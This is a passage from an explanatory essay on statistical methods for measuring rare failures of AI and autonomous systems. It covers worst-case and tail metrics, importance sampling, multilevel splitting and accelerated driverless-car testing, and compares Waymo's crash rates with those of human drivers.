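Sun and colleagues also argue that threats identify difficult scenes more reliably than displacement error does, because different planners tend to share them. The scenes with threats overlapped by 73% between planners, compared with 56% for the tenth of scenes where each planner's displacement error was worst. This comparison is biased against displacement error, because the sets of scenes with threats each contain more than half the scenes and would overlap heavily by chance, while two randomly chosen tenths would share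 only about a tenth of their scenes.

### When an average is good enough

Averages rank systems correctly if failures of every kind shrink in the same proportion. If an update halves the error rate in every state and leaves everything else unchanged, it halves both the average error rate and the expected loss. Developers can then measure the common errors and infer the improvement in rare ones, which takes far fewer prompts than measuring the rare ones directly. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. By the same calculation, a drop from 20% to 10% requires about 155, and one from 0.01% to 0.005% about 370,000.

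In *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), average harm scores ranked language models almost identically to scores on the worst cases. The study gave eleven models 901 socially sensitive prompts, had three models (two of them among the eleven) judge the harm in each answer, and compared the mean harm score with the mean over the worst 5% of prompts. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed places, and their scores were close on both measures. The overall mean also separated the models more widely in relative terms, with the highest score about 14 times the lowest, compared with five times for the worst 5%. *SHARP* concludes that averages hide large differences in the tail, but its results support the use of averages more than that conclusion does.

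This agreement may not extend to catastrophes. For the models at either end of the ranking, the worst 5% of prompts contributed between a fifth and a half of the mean, so the mean already reflected those prompts. It would reflect catastrophes much less if the score counted each one as a single error. Rare failures also need not decline along with common ones. In the invented 1,000-step example, the new version made half as many routine errors but twice as many critical ones.

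Worst-case scores have the opposite fault, since a case that nobody will meet can determine the result. They also depend on how hard the tester searches for failures. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) tested models on 60 medical cases, ten times each. When only the worst of the ten answers counted, the score of the best model, MedGPT, fell by about a third, and the scores of Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds. With a hundred answers per case, they would probably have fallen further. A patient who asks once is unlikely to get an answer as bad as the worst of ten, but a hospital that asks thousands of times will get many of them.

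An attacker can also make an unlikely case happen on purpose. For instance, superhuman Go programs have lost to weak opponents who played in ways that ordinary opponents never would.

### Between the average and the worst case

Several measures give more weight to bad results without letting a single case determine the score. The simplest is the worst-group score, which is the result for the category of cases the system handles worst. For MiMo-RL, it would be the 97% on self-harm that the average concealed. This score only works if the tester has thought of the right categories, and small categories can make the system look worse than it is by chance. If a model's true attack success rate were 70% in all ten categories, and each had 35 prompts, the highest measured rate would typically be about 82%.

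Conditional value-at-risk, the mean loss in the worst fraction of cases, doesn't need categories. If $L$ is the loss in one case and $\alpha$ is the fraction, say 5%, then

$$\text{CVaR} = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid L \ge q\big],$$

where $q$ is the loss that only the worst 5% of cases reach or exceed. (With ties at $q$, testers count just enough of the tied cases to make up 5%.) The measure requires a loss for each case, so it can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

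Averaging only the worst 5% of cases also helps less with very rare catastrophes than one might expect. Suppose one case in 10,000 produces a loss of 1,000,000 and all others produce none. The mean loss is 100, and the mean of the worst 5% is 2,000, or 20 times as much. Whenever all the losses fall within the worst 5% of cases, the two measures differ only by this factor and rank systems identically. Small samples also remain a problem, because a test of 1,000 cases would miss the catastrophe about 90% of the time and put both measures at zero.

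Even when a test includes tail cases, it has few of them. The worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, and Abhishek and colleagues could not reliably separate some neighbouring models. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) tries to make better use of a limited number of samples. It uses a trial run to find which steps of a task vary most and most influence the worst outcomes, then devotes most of the remaining samples to those steps.

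Probabilistic robustness applies a similar compromise to perturbations. Robust accuracy counts an input as a failure if even one allowed perturbation changes the label. Probabilistic robustness instead measures the share of perturbations that leave the label correct:

$$PR(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label of input $x$, and $\delta$ is a random perturbation no larger than $\gamma$. A developer can accept a small share of failures, such as one in 1,000, instead of requiring none. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a compromise between ordinary training, which is accurate but brittle, and adversarial training, which it calls overly conservative.

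*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers trained with 13 methods. In most cases, adversarial training, the conservative method, improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. It also improved worst-case robustness, but accuracy on undisturbed images was lower.

Probabilistic robustness suits accidental disturbances, provided that the random perturbations resemble real ones. Independent pixel noise, for example, doesn't look much like rain on a lens. Probabilistic robustness gives little protection against an attacker. A classifier that withstands 99.9% of perturbations may be good enough for bad weather, but an attacker with access to its gradients can use them to find one of the other 0.1%.

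## How can tests focus on dangerous states and still measure the true failure rate?

Naive sampling spends nearly all its runs on situations in which the system almost never fails. To measure a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%, a tester needs about 100 failures. For a rate of one in a billion, that takes 100 billion runs, as Owen (2018) works out in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on simulation methods. A tester who mostly runs dangerous situations will see failures much sooner, but a far larger share of runs will fail than would in use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight.

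### Weighting each failure

Suppose 1% of a car's trips are in freezing rain, and a tester runs half of all tests in it. Those trips are 50 times as common in the test as on the road, so each failure in freezing rain should count as 1/50 of a failure. Trips in other weather are about half as common in the test, so each failure there should count about double.

In general, let $p(x)$ be the probability of meeting the starting situation $x$ in use, and $q(x)$ the probability of drawing it in the test. The altered distribution $q$ is called the proposal distribution. If $C_i$ is 1 when run $i$ fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate after $n$ runs is

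$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure rate. To see why, let $f(x)$ be the failure probability from $x$. The expected value of each term is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = P_{\text{fail}}.$$

The proposal $q(x)$ cancels out, so a bad choice can't bias the estimate as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever the system could fail in use. A tester who leaves out a type of situation will never count its failures. The tester also needs to know $p(x)$, because any error in it makes the weights wrong.

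### How often to test dangerous situations

A bad proposal can still make the estimate very noisy. The variance of each term is its average square minus $P_{\text{fail}}^2$, and only the average square depends on $q$. Since $C$ is always 0 or 1, $C^2 = C$, and the average square is $\sum_x p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives its lowest possible value:

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)} \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\Big)^2,$$

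with equality when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. So if one situation is 100 times as likely to end in failure as another, the tester should oversample it by a factor of 10.

Oversampling by the full factor of 100 has no advantage over naive sampling if every situation has some chance of failing. In that case, a proposal proportional to $p(x)f(x)$ has an average square of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, the same as for naive sampling, because the test visits routine situations so rarely that a failure there gets a very large weight.

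The square root appears because the same starting point can lead to failure on one run and success on the next. If each starting point always fails or never does, $f(x)$ is 0 or 1 and the square root changes nothing. The best proposal then draws only failures, and the estimate has no variance. According to Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, statisticians have known this since the 1950s but derived the version for random outcomes only recently. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proved that version for pass-or-fail tests in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, had already proved a version for outcomes of any size. If a failure at $x$ causes a loss of $c(x)$ and the tester wants the mean loss, their formula gives a proposal proportional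 to $p(x)\,c(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. Doubling the loss therefore doubles how often to test a starting point, while doubling the failure probability raises it by only 41%.

### A worked example

Suppose 1% of the situations a system meets are dangerous and the rest are routine.

| | Routine | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Share of situations in use | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
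| Share of all failures in use | 1% | 99% |
| Share of runs under the best proposal | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Weight of one failure | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

The true failure rate is about 1 in 9,900. Estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 990,000 naive runs, or about 38,700 with the best proposal. Half of the 38,700 test routine situations, where the tester will probably see no failures. These runs are still worth running because a failure in a routine situation counts 100 times as much in the estimate as one in a dangerous situation, and it would count even more if the tester ran fewer routine situations.

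In practice, the tester doesn't know $f(x)$ and has to use a predictor, which may be wrong. Suppose 0.1% of situations fail one time in ten, but the predictor rates them as routine. These situations double the true failure rate to about 1 in 5,000. Only about 19 of the 38,700 runs will test them, and there is a 14% chance that none of those runs will fail.

When that happens, the tester will typically see about 194 failures, all in the dangerous situations the predictor knew about. The estimate will be half the true rate, but its calculated standard error will be only about 7%, so the tester will see no sign of a problem. The estimate is still unbiased, because in other repetitions of the test a few hidden failures with large weights will make it too high. But its true relative standard error is 36%, the same as for 38,700 naive runs. This is a failure of coverage, the extent to which a test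 method can reach every way the system fails.

### Predicting failures from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues applied this approach to agents trained by reinforcement learning in two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, the agent controlled a human-like body and failed if the body fell over. The starting situation was the shape of the track in the first task and the body's initial pose in the second.

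It was hard to collect enough failures to train a predictor. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, and its whole training had taken fewer than 300,000. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on failures by less capable versions of the agent from earlier in training. The training records already contained this data, so they needed no new runs. The predictor was a neural network that received the starting situation, how far training had progressed and how much random noise was in the agent's actions.

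To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling:

1. Draw a starting situation from the true distribution.
2. Keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f$ is now the prediction, and otherwise draw again.
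3. Run the agent and, if it fails, record $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$.
4. Average the recorded values over all runs, counting successes as 0, and multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over a large number of situations from the true distribution.

The last step is cheap because it uses only the predictor.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, naive | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
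| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, naive | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are for getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings in time were smaller because training the predictor took about 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including training time, search was 27 times faster than naive sampling for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

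A simpler search, which reran the starting situations that had caused failures in training, took about 10,000 humanoid episodes. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starting poses without becoming safe in general.

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. Under naive sampling, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the researchers could not use the results to choose between those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version that was over three times as reliable as the naive choice. Reliability went up and down during training, so taking the last version wouldn't have solved the problem.

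### Why search gains more than estimation

Testers who only need to find a failure can stop at the first one, so they can concentrate on the most dangerous starting point. To estimate the failure rate, they have to account for every type of failure, including those in situations that rarely fail. In the worked example, running only dangerous situations finds a failure in 100 runs on average instead of 9,900, a 99-fold gain, while estimation improves only 26-fold. If one situation in a billion always failed, a tester who knew about it could find a failure in a single run, but knowing about it would hardly improve the estimate.

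In the humanoid results, the poses the search selected led to a fall about 3% of the time, compared with 0.0009% for ordinary poses. Picking the worst of 100,000 poses instead of 10,000 reduced the search from 33 episodes to 11. Focusing this heavily on dangerous poses would make an estimate of the failure rate worse, since even sampling in full proportion to the failure probability can be no better than naive sampling.

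### When the finished agent fails in new ways

Uesato and colleagues assume that an agent fails in roughly the same situations as its weaker versions. If the finished agent fails in a new way, the predictor may rate those situations as safe, as with the hidden region. They acknowledge that a limited test will then often underestimate the failure rate.

They give two reasons to expect this to be uncommon. First, a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure probabilities, though this helps little by itself because multiplying every prediction by the same factor leaves the proposal unchanged. Second, and more helpfully, the humanoid predictor gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data, so unfamiliar situations get more runs.

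Coverage was good in the experiments, since the estimates came close to failure rates measured by naive testing over 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. The same check would be infeasible for a system that fails once in a billion episodes, because it would require too many episodes.

The proposed remedy is to run naive sampling alongside importance sampling. If the naive runs produce several failures, the tester uses the naive estimate, and otherwise the importance sampling estimate. This takes at most twice as many runs as naive sampling alone. In the hidden-region example, 38,700 naive runs would produce about eight failures, half of them in the hidden region, and would find no failures there only 2% of the time.

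But this works only if failures are common enough for naive sampling to find. If every failure in the example were 100 times rarer, the naive runs would have a more than 90% chance of producing none, and in that case the tester would have to rely on the estimate with the blind spot. Even without a failure, the naive runs would put an upper bound of about 1 in 13,000 on the failure rate by the rule of three, however bad the predictor was.

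Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, combines the two kinds of run in a single estimate. The tester draws a fraction $\lambda$ of the situations from the true distribution and the rest from a proposal $q_0$:

$$q(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,q_0(x).$$

No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$, so a single failure is less likely to dominate the estimate. Hesterberg generally sets $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The higher value protects much better against a predictor that assigns failures far too low a probability. If the predicted failure probability in the hidden region were one in a billion, 38,700 runs from the predictor's proposal would miss every failure there 94% of the time. This falls to 64% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 14% with $\lambda = 0.5$.

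A tester can use a predictor more cautiously, as a control variate. The tester draws every situation from the true distribution and uses the predictions only to subtract some of the random variation from the estimate. As *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) points out, the result is unbiased for any classifier, whereas the quality of an importance-sampling estimate depends on how well the proposal covers the failures. However, control variates don't make failures more frequent, so the tester still has to run enough tests to see some.

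### Multilevel splitting

Two older methods need no predictor, but they do need a graded score that shows how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of likelier events. If one encounter in ten brings the aircraft closer than some distance, one in ten of those brings them closer still, and the fifth such step is a collision, the collision probability is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. The tester estimates each step separately, and none of them is rare. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describe a version that sets its own thresholds:

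1. Draw a batch of test cases from the true distribution, run them and score each one.
2. Set a threshold that only the most dangerous cases pass, for example the worst tenth.
3. Discard the other cases and replace them with copies of the ones that passed.
4. Change the copies at random, using a procedure that respects how likely each case is in use and rejects any change that takes a case back across the threshold.
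5. Repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure, then multiply together the shares that passed at each level.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 runs with its method, compared with 10 million with naive sampling. If a system fails one-tenth as often, the method needs only one more level, which adds about 20,000 runs in the paper's example, while naive sampling needs ten times as many runs.

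Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is unbiased if each replacement is an exact, independent draw from the cases beyond the threshold. In practice, replacements start as copies, so they tend to resemble the originals. If all the survivors of an early level are heading for the same type of failure, their copies may never reach another type. Norden and colleagues recognise that the number of samples and the random changes limit which failures the method can discover.

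### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method also moves the threshold gradually, but it produces a proposal distribution for importance sampling. The tester first chooses a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to simulated traffic in rounds. In each round, the tester draws cases from the current proposal, selects the most dangerous ones, weights these by $p(x)/q(x)$ and refits the proposal to them. The method is named after the measure of how far the proposal is from the ideal one, which contains only failures.

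Suppose a controller fails when a gust of wind is more than six standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a billion gusts. The first batch of simulated gusts will almost certainly contain no failures, but its strongest tenth is centred at about 1.8 standard deviations. If the tester centres the proposal there and repeats the process, the centre moves to about 3.3, then 4.8, then 6.2. More than half of the simulated gusts then cause a failure, and the weights correct for this oversampling to give the true failure rate of about one in a billion.

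The method can give a wrong estimate when there is more than one way to fail. In one of Owen's examples, a failure occurs when either of two independent quantities exceeds six standard deviations. The proposal, a single bell curve, shifts towards one failure region and misses the other, so the estimate is about half the true value.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, found that testers might not notice when a method underestimates the failure rate. In their example with two failure regions, the cross-entropy method with one bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, yet its calculated relative error was under 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy method was accurate with two bell curves, but a tester seldom knows in advance how many are needed. Cao and Choe's method chooses the number automatically,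 but it can fit only the failures that appear in its samples.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the exact rate. They train a classifier to find a region guaranteed to contain every failure, then measure that region's probability. The guarantee requires that if one disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as large in every respect does too. This is plausible when the disturbance is how hard the car ahead brakes, but a neural network can fail on a moderate disturbance and handle a larger one.

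### Which method suits which test

If the only results are pass or fail, multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method can't start working until some runs fail. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not comparing their predictor with these methods. But both of their tasks had an obvious graded score. For the car, it was the distance to the wall, and for the humanoid, it was the height of its head, which they already used to define a fall. Their results therefore don't establish that the predictor is better than the older methods on these tasks. The older methods might still have struggled, because the humanoid can stand at full height until just before it falls.

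When no natural score exists, a tester can try to learn one. Wang and colleagues do this for multilevel splitting by measuring how closely a case resembles known failures, so the tester needs examples of failures to start from. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses pass or fail results directly to build a statistical model of where failures are likely, then draws more cases from that region.

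If a suitable score exists, the choice depends mostly on how many quantities the tester can vary. According to Corso and colleagues, multilevel splitting copes better with many quantities because it doesn't have to describe the dangerous cases with a formula. The cross-entropy method is better suited to a handful of quantities, and engineers can use its proposal to generate new failures to study.

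### Disturbing only the critical steps

Importance sampling becomes much harder when a test involves a long series of random disturbances, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps with random sensor noise, and only ten of them affect whether the system fails. If the tester shifts the noise by a tenth of a standard deviation at every step, the shifts at the other 990 steps don't make failures any more likely. But they make the weights vary so much that the test needs about 20,000 times as many runs. (Each shifted step multiplies the average squared weight by $e^{0.01}$, and $e^{9.9}$ is about 20,000.)

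Owen gives an example with just ten random quantities, the times needed for the tasks in a software project. Owen wanted to estimate the chance that the project would take more than 70 days. When Owen made every task four times as long on average, one run out of 10,000 had 43% of the total weight, so the estimate was almost worthless. Four of the tasks were on the critical path, so any delay to them would delay the whole project. Lengthening only those four gave an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, with about 1/1,200 of the variance of naive sampling.

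A criticality measure could serve the same purpose for an AI system by showing which steps are worth disturbing. Those steps may differ from one episode to the next, so the proposal distribution has to depend on the system's current state. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* trains such a proposal to choose each disturbance. On four simulated systems, it estimated failure probabilities more accurately than naive sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

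## What has this approach achieved for driverless cars?

Researchers have taken this idea furthest with driverless cars, because driving until enough crashes happen takes far too long. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long, using human driving in the United States in 2013 as their benchmark.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
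|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far, and about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

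A simulator can cover the distance faster, but the rarity of crashes also makes it hard to learn from simulated driving. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the root cause of the difficulty in making driverless cars safe is the scarcity of safety-critical events in traffic scenes with many variables. A network trained on ordinary traffic gets almost only uneventful steps, and their random variation obscures the few useful examples. Testers who want to train simulated drivers to provoke crashes face the same problem, since untrained ones hardly ever cause any.

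### Removing the uneventful steps

Feng, Sun and colleagues tackled both problems in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They placed a driverless car in simulated traffic and trained the drivers around it. They defined a state as uncritical if nothing those drivers do there changes the car's chance of crashing. In practice, they judged this using a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second.

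Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uncritical states from the training record and connects each remaining state to the next. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second vehicle changed lanes and caused a collision. Removing the 28 uncritical steps in between makes it much easier for the learning algorithm to trace the crash back to the cut-in.

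Throwing away data often biases the result, but here it doesn't. The algorithm adjusts the drivers' policy $\pi$ after each step by an amount proportional to the action value $q(s,a)$ times $\nabla\pi(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$. In an uncritical state, every action has the same value $v(s)$, so the expected adjustment is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,v(s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = v(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0,$$

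because the probabilities always add up to 1. Uncritical steps therefore add noise and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues tested this approach on a three-lane highway, where the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the driverless car. Each vehicle had 33 possible manoeuvres every tenth of a second, giving about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. The network earned 20 points for a crash and none otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version, which discarded 99.3% of the steps, learned to cause crashes.

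### From crashes to a crash rate

That experiment was a failure search, so it says nothing about how often the car would crash in normal traffic. To estimate the rate, Feng and colleagues gave the network a narrower task:

1. At each critical moment, the criticality measure picks one nearby vehicle and a dangerous manoeuvre for it.
2. The network sets the probability that the vehicle makes this manoeuvre.
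3. If the vehicle doesn't make it, it behaves as it would in normal traffic, and all other vehicles do so throughout.
4. The tester gives each crash an importance weight to recover the rate in normal traffic.

Steps between the critical moments don't change the weight, so the test avoids the exploding weights that come from disturbing every step.

During training, the network loses points for each crash in proportion to the crash's weight, because heavily weighted crashes make the estimate noisy. If the network generated its own training runs, it could avoid this penalty by not causing those crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore generated the runs with a fixed rule that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. When they used runs generated by the network instead, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

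### How large is the speed-up?

Feng and colleagues counted the runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Runs in normal traffic | Runs with trained drivers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
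| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the trained drivers made crashes about 20,000 times as common, but testing was only 2,100 times faster because the weights vary from crash to crash. The tester therefore needs about 290 crashes to get the precision that 30 would give in normal traffic.

These figures leave out the computation used to train the drivers, which ran on 500 processor cores. A developer can train the drivers once and use them in several tests, since they gave a similar speed-up with a second simulated car.

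The famous 100,000-fold speed-up comes only from the test tracks. Feng and colleagues put a real Lincoln with open-source driving software on a 4 km highway loop and on Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan, and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. They estimated that their full traffic model would need about 10,000 laps, so they used a simplified one. That estimate implies a speed-up of about 1,000, so most of the extra factor of 100 seems to come from the simplified traffic. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives a factor of one thousand in its headline, which matches the estimate for the full traffic model, but a saving of 99.99% in its text, which would be a factor of 10,000.

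To check that the weights gave the right crash rate, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulations of normal traffic on the two-lane highway, and the rates agreed. But at the rate they report, those simulations would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could easily have missed an error of 20%. The check is even weaker for individual types of crash. No such check was practical on the test tracks.

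### Searching for the likeliest crash

Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to driverless cars in 2018, also trains an adversary to control the car's surroundings. But its adversary looks for the most probable series of disturbances that ends in a crash:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad\text{such that the car crashes.}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, such as a pedestrian's sudden movement or an error in a sensor reading. The adversary receives a small penalty for a likely disturbance, a larger one for an unlikely disturbance, and a very large one if the run ends without a crash. The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole series, so the series with the smallest total penalty is the most likely route to a crash.

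Finding the most likely route to a crash gives engineers a plausible crash to study, whereas an adversary rewarded for any crash may produce one that requires several drivers to behave absurdly at once. It doesn't give a crash rate, because there are many other routes to a crash. If the most likely route has a probability of one in a billion and a thousand others are each half as likely, the true rate is about 500 in a billion.

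### Unbiased compared with what?

Feng and colleagues call their estimate "unbiased" because it has the same expected value as a test in simulated normal traffic. They add that such a test can represent real-world safety because they built the traffic model from recordings of real driving. The mathematics proves that the expected values match, but not that the simulated test represents real-world safety. O'Kelly and colleagues likewise define the risk as a probability under "standard traffic conditions", so their estimate also depends on how well the tester models those conditions.

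An error in the traffic model causes an error in the estimated crash rate. Suppose a crash requires a cut-in followed by a badly timed lane change, and the model gives each event half its true probability. The estimated rate for that type of crash will be a quarter of the true rate, and running more tests will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The model is also likely to be least accurate for dangerous manoeuvres, because the recordings contain so few of them.

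The model draws each driver's next manoeuvre using only the current positions and speeds, not what the driver did before. A real driver looking at a phone may ignore the road for two seconds, which is 20 steps in a row. If a driver has a 10% chance of not reacting at each step and the model draws each step separately, it will almost never produce 20 failures in a row. I expect this to matter most for rear-end crashes.

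A weak criticality measure does less harm. If it misses a critical state, the other drivers behave normally there, so the estimate remains unbiased. But crashes from that state stay as rare as in normal traffic, and a test of 117 laps would almost certainly contain none. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing predictors tend either to be too cautious or to overlook dangerous events. To fix this, they train a predictor in stages, increasing the share of dangerous events in the data each time.

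The tests left out some causes of crashes. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but left weather and temporary changes to the road for later work. The track tests didn't cover perception either. The researchers drew virtual vehicles into the camera image, but the driving software received those vehicles' positions by radio and found its own with high-precision GPS, so a car whose cameras can't pick out a grey lorry at dusk could have passed. The track tests did include real steering, braking and computing delays, which a pure simulation has to approximate.

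### What miles on real roads can settle

In 2023, Feng and colleagues judged driverless cars to be well behind human drivers in safety. Their evidence was weak because they compared how often driverless cars disengaged with how often people crash. Much better evidence now comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

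| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so Waymo has driven enough miles to settle the comparison for all three outcomes on the streets where it operates. Some types of crash are still uncertain, such as head-on crashes in which an airbag went off. Waymo had nine of these, compared with an expected 13, and that difference could be chance.

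Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read individual crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

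The two injury results are almost the same even though the human benchmarks are very different. Waymo uses 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, after adjusting for unreported injuries and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.49. The choice of benchmark therefore probably didn't produce the result, although both studies rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. About half the Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving any better, but this can't explain the fall in airbag crashes.

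It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test this, and it doesn't publish fatal crashes separately. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo has had none or one, the difference is probably real, but two or three, the most that the table above allows, could still be due to chance.

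Kalra and Paddock's table lists 11 billion miles as the driving needed to detect a 20% improvement, but a larger improvement takes much less driving to detect. If driverless cars cut the death rate by 80%, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to detect the difference from the same national benchmark.

Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests concentrate on states with very high stakes, but only ones where a person failed, so they can't uncover situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't.

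Road mileage could also provide the check that Feng and colleagues' method lacks. A developer could use trained traffic to predict the injury-crash rate of software already on the road, then compare it with the actual rate. With 183 crashes, the actual rate is known to within about 15%, which is precise enough to reveal a seriously wrong traffic model. A poor match would be a clear warning, though even a good match for injuries wouldn't guarantee accurate predictions of deaths.

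For most other companies, neither comparison is possible, because they publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, but couldn't calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which lets it include every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator. This shows which types are unusually common among a company's crashes, but not whether its cars crash more often than human drivers do.

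Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because the company has driven too few miles on them. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo said the stoppage followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

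## How are rare failures of language models measured?

A crash rate estimated in simulation is only as accurate as the traffic model behind it. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one at random. Testers who can read those probabilities can therefore calculate exactly how likely the model was to write a given answer, without having to estimate it. This gives importance sampling the correct $p(x)$ for answers, though there is no such formula for what users will type.

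### Unusual requests and unusual answers

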